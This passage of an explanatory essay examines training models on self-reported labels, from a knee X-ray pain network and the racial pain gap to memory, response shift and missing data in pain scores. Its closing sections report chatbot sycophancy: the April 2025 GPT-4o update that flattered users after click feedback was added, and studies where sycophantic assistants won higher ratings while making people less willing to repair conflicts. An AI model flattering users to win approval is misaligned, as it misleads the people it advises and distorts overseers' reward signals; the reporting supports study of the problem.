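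The images covered chests, necks, hands and breasts but not knees, so the study shows only that a knee network might be able to detect race. Other evidence is weaker. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas and colleagues report signs of race in the internal data of chest X-ray models, but three of their 13 detection methods give positive results even on random numbers, and most of the other ten found nothing. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that predictions of race transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to rely on other differences between the groups. That is reassuring about ultrasound, but a network that detects race indirectly can distort a comparison between races just as one that detects it directly can.

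### What the original checks rule out

Pierson and colleagues knew the model could be using shortcuts and ran a series of checks. Several of these checks use the slope of reported pain on predicted pain. Before any adjustment, the slope was 0.94, so patients whose predicted pain was 10 points worse reported pain that was 9.4 points worse on average.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
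| The prediction is just a finer scale than the grade | Cut it into five bands | Accounts for 15% of the variation in pain; the grade accounts for 10% |
| It reweights features radiologists already record | Adjust for all 19 features | Slope 0.95 |
| It reflects the clinical site | Train on four sites, test on the fifth, for each site in turn | Accounts for 31% of the racial gap on average; the grade accounts for 7% |
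| It reflects body weight | Test within four BMI bands | Better than the grade in every band |
| It reflects site, visit, age, sex, BMI, past injury and other traits together | Adjust for all of them | Slope 0.77 |
| It reflects race, income or education | Adjust for all three, and test within each group | Slope 0.83; better than the grade in every group |

The test on a fifth site is the best answer to the concern raised by the beer study. The network had not trained on any images from that site, and all the patients in each comparison came from the same place, so the network could not use the site to distinguish Black patients from the rest. Differences in equipment within a site might still matter, but only if they tracked both pain and race among that site's patients. The share of the gap explained was lower in this test, at 31% compared with 43% for all patients together. Some of the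 drop may reflect lost shortcuts and some the smaller training set, and the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 31% is an average over single sites.

The checks on body weight are fairly convincing too. The bands are broad, so weight differences within them could still contribute to the result, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. A heavier body also puts more load on the knee, so weight is not purely a nuisance variable like the darkness of an image.

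Heatmaps are weaker evidence. Pierson and colleagues covered small patches of an X-ray one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In their published example, the patches that mattered most were in and around the joint. But *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the network for refried beans also had plausible-looking maps. *Mask of Truth*, which tested the effect of hiding parts of medical images, notes that a model trained on photographs of the eye may depend on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it. Similarly, if a model used traces of race or body weight in the bone, the heatmap would highlight the joint just as it would for arthritis.

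The adjustment for known features is also incomplete. Radiologists recorded most of the 18 finer readings only for patients who developed visible arthritis in at least one knee during the study, and Pierson and colleagues set the missing readings to zero for everyone else. Patients with pain and a nearly clean X-ray are the most interesting cases, but for many of them the check cannot separate a feature unknown to radiologists from a small spur that nobody recorded.

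### Why the check on race falls short

The network's predictions tracked pain among Black patients and among other patients separately, so it had not merely learned to recognize race, though it may have learned that too.

Suppose the network learned some real signs of pain that are equally common in all groups, and also learned to add 5 points of pain to any X-ray that resembles a Black patient's. Adding the same amount for everyone in the group doesn't change the ranking within it, so the predictions pass the test. In the formula for the remaining gap, with a slope of about 0.9, a 5-point difference in the average prediction removes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. Pierson and colleagues found the same reduction, but in this example none of the gap comes from the knee.

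Testing on a fifth site can't rule out that the network is detecting race, because signs of race can carry over between sites. The experiment that left Black patients out of the training data is more informative, because that network could not have learned to associate their X-rays with more pain. It still accounted for about 21% of the gap, more than twice the grade's share. The other half of the effect appeared only when the training data included Black patients. From their X-rays, the network may have learned to recognize real damage that is rare in white patients, as Pierson and colleagues think, or it may have learned to detect race. If race is the only shortcut left, real features of the knee account for between 21% and 43% of the gap.

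A developer could test the objection more cleanly by subtracting each racial group's average pain from the labels of everyone in that group before training. Recognizing race would then no longer help the network predict the label, but real signs of pain still would, because they distinguish patients within each group. If the resulting predictions still accounted for about 40% of the original gap, the objection would be much weaker.

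The MRI scans raise a different difficulty. For 22% of the observations, radiologists had also scored an MRI scan, which shows cartilage, the pads between the bones (the menisci) and lesions in the bone marrow. In that subset, the network's prediction accounted for 52% of the racial gap and the MRI scores for only 2%. Pierson and colleagues take this as a sign that their result does not depend on the weaknesses of X-ray grading. But if Black patients had more hidden damage in the knee, an MRI scan should show some of it. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network can infer cartilage and meniscus damage from ordinary X-rays. Such damage is therefore a natural candidate for the unknown features, but the 2% figure counts against it. One could reply that the MRI scores were crude, since the researchers had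 reduced them to ten yes-or-no variables.

Even a real feature of the knee may be a result of pain rather than its cause. Someone whose knee has hurt for years may use that leg less, which could thin the bone or waste the muscle enough to show on an X-ray. The network could correctly predict pain from these changes, but a surgeon who removed the joint because of them might be treating the wrong thing.

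### What later studies add

The 2023 pain study by Hill and colleagues comes closest to repeating the original. They used the same collection, with 52,917 pairs of X-ray and pain score, and again split the data by patient. They cropped each image to a 14-centimeter square around one knee, partly to cut off marks that identify the site, and trained only on patients' reports, without the radiologists' 19 features. Their predictions accounted for 14% of the variation in pain, close to the earlier 16%. So the original result did not depend on markings at the edge of the image, and it probably did not depend much on the experts' extra labels. But cropping cannot remove differences in contrast or sharpness, and the study did not examine the racial gap.

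Its other figures are easy to misread. A version of the network that predicted whether a pain score was below 50, meaning severe pain, was 96% accurate but found only 4 of the 472 knees with such scores. It was accurate because severe pain was rare and it almost never predicted it. The researchers also report that a network identified 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. Without the rate of false alarms, this figure is little evidence that the network found hidden damage. At a similar threshold, across all grades, the network wrongly flagged 39% of the knees with less pain.

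Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, also used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and predicted current pain with an AUC of 0.72. Their model also received clinical data such as BMI, so it is unclear how much of that result came from the scan. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* studied 359 people in their seventies in the English county of Hertfordshire, using a network that assigned Kellgren-Lawrence grades. Among women, the network's grades separated those with pain from those without about as well as the clinicians' grades did, and a model that imitates clinicians can hardly be expected to do much better.

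No published study appears to have tested the racial-gap result on patients from outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that forecast how knee arthritis develops. Of these, 32 trained models on Osteoarthritis Initiative data, only 27% tested a model on outside data, and only two predicted worsening symptoms alone. The median AUC fell from 0.81 on familiar data to 0.75 on outside data. The review excluded studies of current severity, so it does not cover the pain model, but a similar drop there would not be surprising.

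Outside data confirm the pattern that prompted the original question. Price, Adleberg and colleagues (2024), in *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset*, released X-rays from 83,011 patients at four hospitals affiliated with Emory University in Atlanta, 40% of them Black. On a scale from 0 to 10, knee pain averaged 4.7 among Black patients and 3.6 among white patients. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 of these patients into three groups by age, X-ray severity, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 54% of the group with much more pain than their X-rays would suggest, and about 30% of each of the other two. Patients in this high-pain group were also slower to receive a knee replacement than the older patients with severe visible damage, even after adjustment for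 X-ray grade, pain, age, sex and race. Because the researchers used pain to form the groups, the overrepresentation of Black patients in the high-pain group partly restates that they report more pain, and it does not show what causes the pain.

Causes outside the knee probably contribute too. *Elucidating factors contributing to disparities in pain* (2023) found that differences in pain between sociodemographic groups shrank once the researchers accounted for environment and behavior, with income and BMI among the important predictors. This is compatible with the X-ray result because poverty can wear out a knee through heavy work and also make the same knee hurt more. The shares of a pain gap explained by knee damage and by living conditions can therefore overlap, so they need not add up to 100%.

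As of late 2026, there is good evidence that X-rays in the Osteoarthritis Initiative contain information about pain that the standard grade omits, and that training on patients' reports can recover some of it. It is less certain that this information explains 43% of the racial gap in pain. Nobody has identified the X-ray features involved or shown that treating patients according to the predictions makes them better off.

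The Emory collection would allow a much better test. A developer could train the network on the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with group averages removed from the labels, and see how much of Emory's 1.1-point gap the predictions account for. Radiologists would first have to grade a sample of the X-rays, because the collection's grades come from a model that had matched experts only 76% of the time on other data. The pain scores are also rougher than the KOOS, because staff recorded a single number during routine care and often noted the pain's location only as "lower extremity". If the predictions still accounted for much more of the gap than the new grades did, hidden damage would become the leading explanation for that additional part of the gap. It would still take a trial to find out whether surgery helps these patients.

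## Finding and correcting errors in self-reports

A model trained on patients' pain scores also learns any consistent error in those scores. Self-reports can be wrong in several ways, and correcting one error can introduce another. For example, asking people about their pain several times a day avoids memory errors, but some people get tired of answering and drop out.

### Reasons to change the number

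People sometimes know how much they hurt and report a different number. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, Boring, Walsh and colleagues (2021) asked 90 American students and 248 members of an online panel to explain any occasion when they had over- or underreported their pain. Of the 79 people who gave reasons for reporting too little, 30 wanted to avoid treatment, doctors or bad news, and 22 wanted to seem tough or were embarrassed. Of the 77 who gave reasons for reporting too much, 47 wanted to make sure they got treatment, often because they feared nobody would take them seriously. Without being asked, 122 people said that they do neither. The participants were not recruited as patients and the question was open-ended, so the counts are better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each one is in a clinic.

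Two people had lowered their scores out of deference. One explained that the doctor "knows more than I do about what is wrong with me", so the doctor knew it didn't really hurt that much. The doctor may well know more about the cause, but that is no reason to change a report of the feeling. More people probably deferred, since someone who has fully accepted the doctor's view will not think of the lower score as underreporting. Deference is also hard to spot because it brings patients' scores closer to doctors', and a developer may take the agreement as evidence that both are right.

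The developer can detect these errors by randomly assigning patients to give their pain score either to the treating doctor or on a confidential form. If the averages are 6.5 and 6.0, being asked by the doctor raises scores by half a point on average. Exaggeration and understatement can cancel out in the averages, so the developer should also compare the spread of the scores. Another warning sign is a cluster of scores at a threshold. If a ward offers stronger painkillers at 7 and hardly anyone reports a 6, some patients are probably reporting a 7 to get the drug.

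The best correction is to collect training labels separately from treatment decisions and to tell patients who will see their answers. This is more work for patients, who have to answer twice because a confidential score can't guide their care. It also makes scores already in the hospital's records less useful, and some people will take less care over an answer if they think nothing depends on it.

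Subtracting a point from everyone's score to allow for exaggeration would be easier but much worse. It would make honest patients' scores too low and push stoical patients' scores, already too low, down further. People's guesses about who exaggerates are also suspect. When Boring and colleagues asked why other people overreport, 83 of the 196 who gave reasons mentioned motives such as addiction or getting stronger drugs, but only 15 of the 77 who explained their own overreporting did. Some may have hidden their own worst motives, even in an anonymous survey, but many probably just judged strangers more harshly than themselves.

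### Remembered pain

The KOOS questionnaire asks about the past week, so its scores depend on memory as well as pain. In a well-known study of how people remember pain, *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) recorded the pain of 154 patients during colonoscopy and 133 patients during shock-wave treatment to break up kidney stones. Patients' later judgments of the total pain closely followed how much it hurt at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as particularly bad.

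In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) found that adding a short period of mild discomfort to the end of a colonoscopy made the whole procedure seem less unpleasant. The 682 outpatients in their experiment rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients' pain averaged 1.7 in the last three minutes, compared with 2.5 for the others, while the worst pain was about the same in both groups. Afterward, the patients given the extra minutes rated the total discomfort 4.4 out of 10, and the others rated it 4.9.

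In this trial, remembered discomfort correlated best with average pain (0.56), followed by peak pain (0.44) and pain at the end (0.33), so the trial doesn't show that people remember only the peak and the end. Remembered discomfort barely correlated with the procedure's length (0.10), and sedation doesn't explain this, because the correlation was 0.01 among patients who had no anesthetic. Suppose one procedure hurts at a steady 4 for 10 minutes and another at a steady 4 for 30. The second involves three times as much pain, but patients would probably remember the two as about equally bad. Remembered scores are therefore poor labels for total pain and better ones for average pain, though average pain accounted for only 31% of the variation in the scores.

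Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the research on this effect and found that the peak and end of an experience strongly influence how people remember it, more than its duration does. The pattern may not hold for a week of knee pain, however. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the effect weakens after several weeks, and that people's ratings of an ordinary day follow the average of their feelings and depend little on how the day ended. A developer should therefore not try to correct weekly pain scores with a formula based on colonoscopies.

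Momentary ratings, which people usually give on a phone when prompted, can be compared directly with ratings from memory. In *Real-time and recollected ratings of pain, mood, and fatigue in older adults* (Ho, Warren and colleagues, 2025), 26 people rated their pain three times a day for two weeks. The momentary ratings averaged 27.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, but when the researchers phoned the next day and asked for an average from memory, the answers averaged 36.3. People whose pain varied more made larger errors. Longer delays probably make recall less accurate. In *Painful Memories*, 482 older people who had visited an emergency department rated their pain 4.4 out of 10 on average within a week of the visit. Three months later they remembered it as 5.6 on average, and only 37% came within a point of their original score.

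Some comparisons make memory look worse than it is. In *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Pain in Older Adults* (Lukkahatai, Benjasirisan and colleagues, 2026), people with chronic back pain recalled their worst pain in the first week as 6.45, while the ratings on their phones gave 4.81. But the phone figure averages each day's worst pain over the week. The week's worst pain is higher than that average, so the two figures would differ even if everyone remembered perfectly.

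The knee questionnaire does fairly well. In *Relationships between the knee injury and osteoarthritis outcome score (KOOS)*, Overton, Dunn and colleagues (2026) compared it with a week of momentary pain ratings that 86 people with knee arthritis entered on a phone, and found a correlation of 0.69 in the expected direction. Some of the gap between 0.69 and 1 comes from measuring different things rather than from memory error, because the KOOS covers pain during particular activities and the phone ratings covered pain at that moment.

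Momentary ratings are the obvious correction, but providing them takes a lot of effort. Lukkahatai and colleagues received answers to only 44.8% of their prompts, and 61 of the 272 people in the trial never answered one. Low response is not inevitable, since Overton and colleagues had a response rate of 89%. A less demanding compromise is to collect momentary ratings from a few hundred patients, measure how their remembered scores differ, and use the difference to adjust other patients' remembered scores.

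For some prediction targets, what people remember is the right label. In the colonoscopy trial, 64% of patients who ranked the procedure as the mildest of eight unpleasant experiences later returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 45% of those who ranked it the worst. The pain they had reported during the procedure did not predict whether they returned. A developer who wants to predict which patients will skip their next examination should therefore ask them how they remember the last one.

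### When people's standards change

A person's scores can also change because their standards have changed. Researchers call this response shift, and *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes three forms. In recalibration, people use the numbers differently, for example because they have since had severe pain and now reserve a 10 for that. In reprioritization, people's priorities change, as when someone who can no longer run cares more about friends. In reconceptualization, people change what they mean by a word, so that "health" might come to mean being able to live at home.

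*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives an example of recalibration in which a patient rates his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterward. Looking back, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6. His pain improved by 3 points according to the original scores, but by only 1 by his present standard. A model trained to predict improvement would learn to predict a much larger one from the first label than from the second.

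Asking people to rate their earlier state again, as this patient did, is called a then-test. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, it dates from 1979, when researchers found that people reported being more dogmatic after a program meant to make them less so, although they said in interviews that it had helped. They had perhaps become stricter judges of their own dogmatism. But the then-test relies on memory. If patients remember their pain as 1.2 points worse than they reported at the time, as the emergency patients did, a then-test will show a shift even if nobody's standards have changed. Interviews can help, but their results are open to interpretation. *Response shifting* reviewed 14 interview-based studies that looked for response shift, and the researchers inferred it in all 14.

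Disability is the hardest case. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities in the 1990s, and that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders expect much lower ratings, a mismatch known as the disability paradox.

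One explanation is that the reports are distorted. People tend to rate their health against others of about their own age, and they answer differently when they know a survey is addressing them as patients, so "good" may mean good given their circumstances. The other explanation is that the outsiders are wrong. When healthy people imagine a disability, they focus on what they would lose, forget how much of life would stay the same, and underestimate how well people adapt. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* sets out both explanations and concludes from earlier research that changes in how people use the scale can't be the main one.

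*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the nerve disease ALS who use feeding tubes, suggests that people asked about their quality of life name the good things they still experience and treat the disability as a given. If so, they are answering sincerely, but not quite the question the researcher meant. People also don't always adapt fully to disability. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which well-being fell after people became disabled, with long-term declines for some.

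On this evidence, outsiders' ratings are a bad standard for correcting disabled people's reports. Using them that way could be dangerous, because doctors consider quality of life when they decide on treatment, including near the end of life. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* warns that bias against disability can affect judgments of a patient's quality of life when someone else makes them.

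A developer who wants to predict how people regard their lives now should not correct the reports, since a change in what matters to someone is a real change in their life. If the target is improvement over time, the developer does need to correct for recalibration, which is a change in the standards people use to rate themselves. A high rating should not count as evidence that a person needs no help, because someone who has learned to live contentedly without a wheelchair ramp may still need one.

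### Two people, one scale

Even if each person's standard for rating pain never changes, those standards may differ between people. A 10 usually means the worst pain imaginable, and what someone can imagine depends on what they have been through. A few of the people Boring and colleagues surveyed gave lower scores because they believed they could tolerate more pain than others, as though the scale measured pain against an average person's limits.

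Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people that everyone rates on the same scale as themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their own knee pain 6, and then rate three other people:

| Whose knee | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 6 | 6 |
| Someone whose knee aches after an hour's walk | 2 | 4 |
| Someone whose knee hurts on every staircase | 4 | 7 |
| Someone whose knee wakes them most nights | 7 | 9 |

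Ana places her own pain between the staircase and sleepless-nights vignettes. Ben places his between the long-walk and staircase vignettes, so Ana is probably in more pain, although they both rated their pain 6. The simplest correction replaces each score with its position among the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven positions, from below the first to above the last, counting ties. Ana is in position 5 and Ben is in position 3.

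A developer who needs finer scores can convert Ana's 6 to Ben's scale. Her 6 is two-thirds of the way from her 4 to her 7, and two-thirds of the way from Ben's 7 to his 9 is about 8.3. Ana would therefore have answered roughly 8.3 if she used numbers as Ben does, assuming they both space their numbers evenly between vignettes.

The method also makes two larger assumptions. The first is that Ana and Ben picture about the same pain when they read a description, which is doubtful if Ben lives in a bungalow and rarely thinks about stairs. The second is that they judge themselves by the standard they apply to others. A stoic who plays down only their own pain violates this assumption, and so does a patient who exaggerates to get treatment, since neither has any reason to change their ratings of imaginary people. Vignettes therefore correct for differences in how people use numbers, but not for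 the effects of incentives.

Vignettes may be more useful for detecting recalibration. If the radiation patient had rated the same vignettes before and after treatment, a drop in those ratings would have suggested that his standard had changed, without his having to remember anything. The main drawback is the time they take, because three vignettes turn one question into four. If the aim is only to correct for differences between groups, such as speakers of two languages, only a random sample from each group needs to rate the vignettes.

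### Missing answers

Missing scores can bias a model as much as wrong ones. If 100 patients have knees that look the same on an X-ray, and half have pain of 8 and half have pain of 3, their average pain is 5.5. But if only 30% of the patients with more pain and 60% of those with less return the questionnaire, the developer gets fifteen 8s and thirty 3s, which average 4.7. The model will predict about 4.7 for such knees, and collecting more questionnaires in the same way won't correct the bias.

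Developers can look for this problem by comparing people who answered with people who didn't, using recorded details such as age or earlier pain scores. In the back pain trial, older participants answered fewer prompts. The usual correction is to give more weight to answers from groups that respond less. If 25% of patients over 80 reply and 50% of younger patients do, each answer from the older group counts double. This works only if the older patients who replied have pain similar to those who didn't, and it adds noise because the result depends more heavily on a few people's answers. Phoning a random sample of the people who didn't reply is a better test of that assumption, but it takes staff time and some people will still not answer.

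Some patients can no longer understand the question, so reminders won't get a report from them. Dementia was more common among the emergency patients whom the researchers could not include in the three-month comparison.

### Speaking for people who cannot report

Staff assess pain in people with advanced dementia using observational scales, which are checklists of signs such as grimacing, moaning and guarding part of the body. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (Smrke, Milošič and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of such signs, of which 20 included facial expressions and 15 included body movements. According to the review, the existing scales have poor or unproven reliability and too little evidence of validity, and they have not been tested for whether they detect change.

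Researchers validate observational pain scales in several ways. Some of the studies that Smrke and colleagues list checked one scale against others. For example, two tested a face-reading app against a checklist that staff fill in. Agreement shows that the tools respond to similar behavior, but that behavior may come from fear or confusion rather than pain. It is more informative to compare a scale with self-reports from patients who can still give them, or to record behavior before and after pain relief. If agitation falls more in patients who receive painkillers than in those who don't, pain was probably causing some of it, though a drug that makes people drowsy could have the same effect.

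Testing a pain detector on people who can speak doesn't show how well it would work for people who can't, such as some people with dementia, whose faces may move differently. In *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026) tested a camera system on 50 patients recovering from surgery. Its scores had a high correlation with the patients' own, at 0.74, but it recognized only 44% of severe pain as severe. All 50 patients were fully alert because the researchers had excluded people who weren't. They had also excluded three people who needed opioids during the test and may have been in the worst pain.

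A relative or regular caregiver can also give a proxy report, an estimate on the patient's behalf. They may know, for instance, that the patient goes quiet when something hurts. While a patient with early dementia can still answer, a developer could collect paired ratings from both the patient and the proxy, then correct the proxy's later ratings for any consistent difference. This works only if the difference stays the same once the patient can no longer answer, which nobody can check directly. Infants have no earlier self-reports, so the evidence has to come from whether their behavior changes after events that should hurt, such as a needle, and settles with pain relief.

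Proxy and observational scores are good enough to train a model that alerts a nurse to possible pain. They can't establish that a quiet patient is comfortable, and a 7 on a checklist isn't equivalent to a self-reported 7. Developers should store the two kinds of score as separate labels.

### Training only on ratings judged reliable

Another approach is to use software to filter out unreliable self-reports. In 2026, Jung, Jun and An trained a model to estimate pain from electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Neuroscience News' *AI System Successfully Decodes and Tracks Pain via EEG* describes the work and reprints the abstract. The researchers exposed 41 people to warmth, cold and the thermal grill illusion, in which harmless warm and cool bars side by side produce a burning feeling. The participants rated their pain. The method estimated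 how reliable each rating was and how much the model could learn from it, and left unreliable or uninformative examples out of training. According to Neuroscience News, it did this by comparing two models' predictions.

Filtering out mistaken self-reports can help. If someone's attention lapses and they report their pain as a 2 instead of a 7, training on the 2 teaches the model something false. A model trained on filtered reports sorted pain into 3, 6 or 10 levels better than the comparison models, and it worked on a kind of heat or cold stimulus that it had not trained on.

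The article presents the system as a way to avoid relying on subjective scores, but the labels were still the participants' own ratings. It also treats different ratings of the same stimulus as a flaw in self-report, when people may feel different amounts of pain. The thermal grill shows this clearly, because its bars do no damage and people's reports are the only evidence that they hurt.

Software that filters out unreliable self-reports can easily discard accurate reports from unusual people. Suppose that a certain pattern of brain activity goes with a pain of 3 in 37 of the 41 people and with a pain of 7 in the other four. Two models trained on everyone will both learn to predict about 3, so a filter that removes reports when the models agree on a different number may discard the four people's accurate 7s. The finished model will then consistently underestimate these people's pain. Its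 average accuracy could still rise, because its predictions improved for the other 37.

The abstract doesn't specify whose ratings the method dropped, so it is unclear whether this happened. This matters more because the researchers hope to use the model for patients who can't communicate. Brain injury or dementia may well have changed those patients' brain activity, which would make them more like the four than the 37. Success with new kinds of heat and cold doesn't show that the model would work for new kinds of people.

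Developers who filter ratings should report how many they drop from each person and group, and should keep every rating in the test data, or they won't see the filter's mistakes. When the filter rejects most of one person's ratings, developers can show that person some of the stimuli again and return the ratings to the training data if the new answers are similar. The same precaution applies to people who rate chatbots' answers, since some are careless and others just disagree with the majority.

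## Using the ratings of the people a language model talks to

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that developers use as labels usually come from the people affected, as patients' pain scores do. The clicks are harder to interpret than pain scores, though, because users aren't answering a stated question and a thumbs-up can mean several things.

Suppose a woman has quarreled with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she should apologize. It replies that she did nothing wrong. She could report that she likes the answer, or that she feels calmer. Two months later, when the sisters may no longer be speaking, she could report whether the advice helped. All three reports could be honest. She is the best source for the first two because they concern her own experience. The third concerns an outcome, and she can't observe how things would have gone with different advice, just as a patient can't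 observe how they would have done without surgery.

People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, so a thumbs-up mostly records whether they liked it. Developers often treat it as a record of whether the answer helped. Whether someone likes an answer and whether it helps them mostly match for a dinner recipe but can differ for personal advice, and the user has no quick way to tell when they do.

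### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

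Developers train such a model on several reward signals at once, such as whether its answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and decide how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A week after the release, OpenAI published its early assessment that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. The company believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It did not report an experiment that removed only the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

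An invented example shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the clicks score the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. The candid answer leads by 0.6 points if the clicks count 0.2 times as much as the main signal, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if they count 0.6 times as much. With the same starting point and drift penalty as in the earlier example of 100 raters, the ideal result of training would be a model that chooses the flattering answer about once in 400 times at the lower weight and 88% of the time at the higher one, even though the users' opinions are the same in both cases.

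OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

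The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and internal signals, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case doesn't simply show that the experts were right and the users wrong. Users may have helped to expose the fault as well as to cause it, because staff monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the release. OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of feedback this was. Written complaints would have been more useful than clicks, because someone who writes that the chatbot praised a terrible plan has named the problem. The company notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though sometimes it may only mean that the user disliked a true answer.

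### Advice that takes the user's side

Several things changed at once in the GPT-4o episode, so it is weak evidence about what users reward. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly in two randomized experiments with 1,604 people.

In the first study, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read an AI response that either took the user's side or agreed with the forum. In the second study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's conduct as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

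Participants then rated the quality of the responses, how right they themselves had been in the conflict, and how likely they were to use the AI again for similar questions. Three more questions measured their willingness to repair it: whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

| Average rating, sycophantic version compared with critical version | Imagined dispute | Own past conflict |
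|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief in having been right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

A developer who trained on the quality ratings would therefore also train the model to make people surer of themselves and less willing to apologize. This is probably harmful in the imagined disputes, since the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. The harm is less clear in the real conflicts, because the critical chatbot condemned participants whatever they had done, and some of those who kept to their position may have been right to.

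Asking users whether the AI was fair would not have solved the problem. Participants described the sycophantic and critical versions as objective about equally often, perhaps because people rarely notice bias in their own favor.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an extended version in *Science* under the same title, adding a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 people. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher. The researchers also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five percent of those who had read critical responses apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. These letters are somewhat better evidence than stated intentions, although participants didn't send them.

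Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison. People heard either that they were right or that they were wrong, so the difference in quality ratings could come from enjoying praise, disliking condemnation, or both.

### Effects over three weeks

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study that did include a neutral assistant. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's answers.

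After each conversation, people with the sycophantic assistant found it more helpful than people with the neutral one did. They also felt better and more understood, and were more inclined to act on the advice. But after three weeks, they felt no more understood by other people and were no more intellectually humble. They spent about as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). This result is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs repeating. A developer who looked only at the ratings after each conversation would have expected a clear benefit, but the later measures showed none.

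None of those later measures recorded whether a particular piece of advice worked. An average score for social satisfaction can't show whether someone who ended a friendship on the assistant's advice was glad or sorry.

Ratings also depended on what people were asked. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognizing people's strengths, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. Another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, and they were no more likely than others to mention useful advice. People can evidently distinguish comfort from good advice when researchers ask about each, but a single overall rating combines the two.

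Ratings from ordinary use also suggest that people's opinions of advice can change after they act on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example because Claude wrote every message the user sent to a romantic partner. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, but less often than average when there were signs that their value judgments or actions had been distorted. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

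This comparison is weaker than an experiment because users choose which conversations to rate. But the drop in approval is what we would expect if some people like a script when they read it and dislike it after using it.

### Whether more flattery brings more approval

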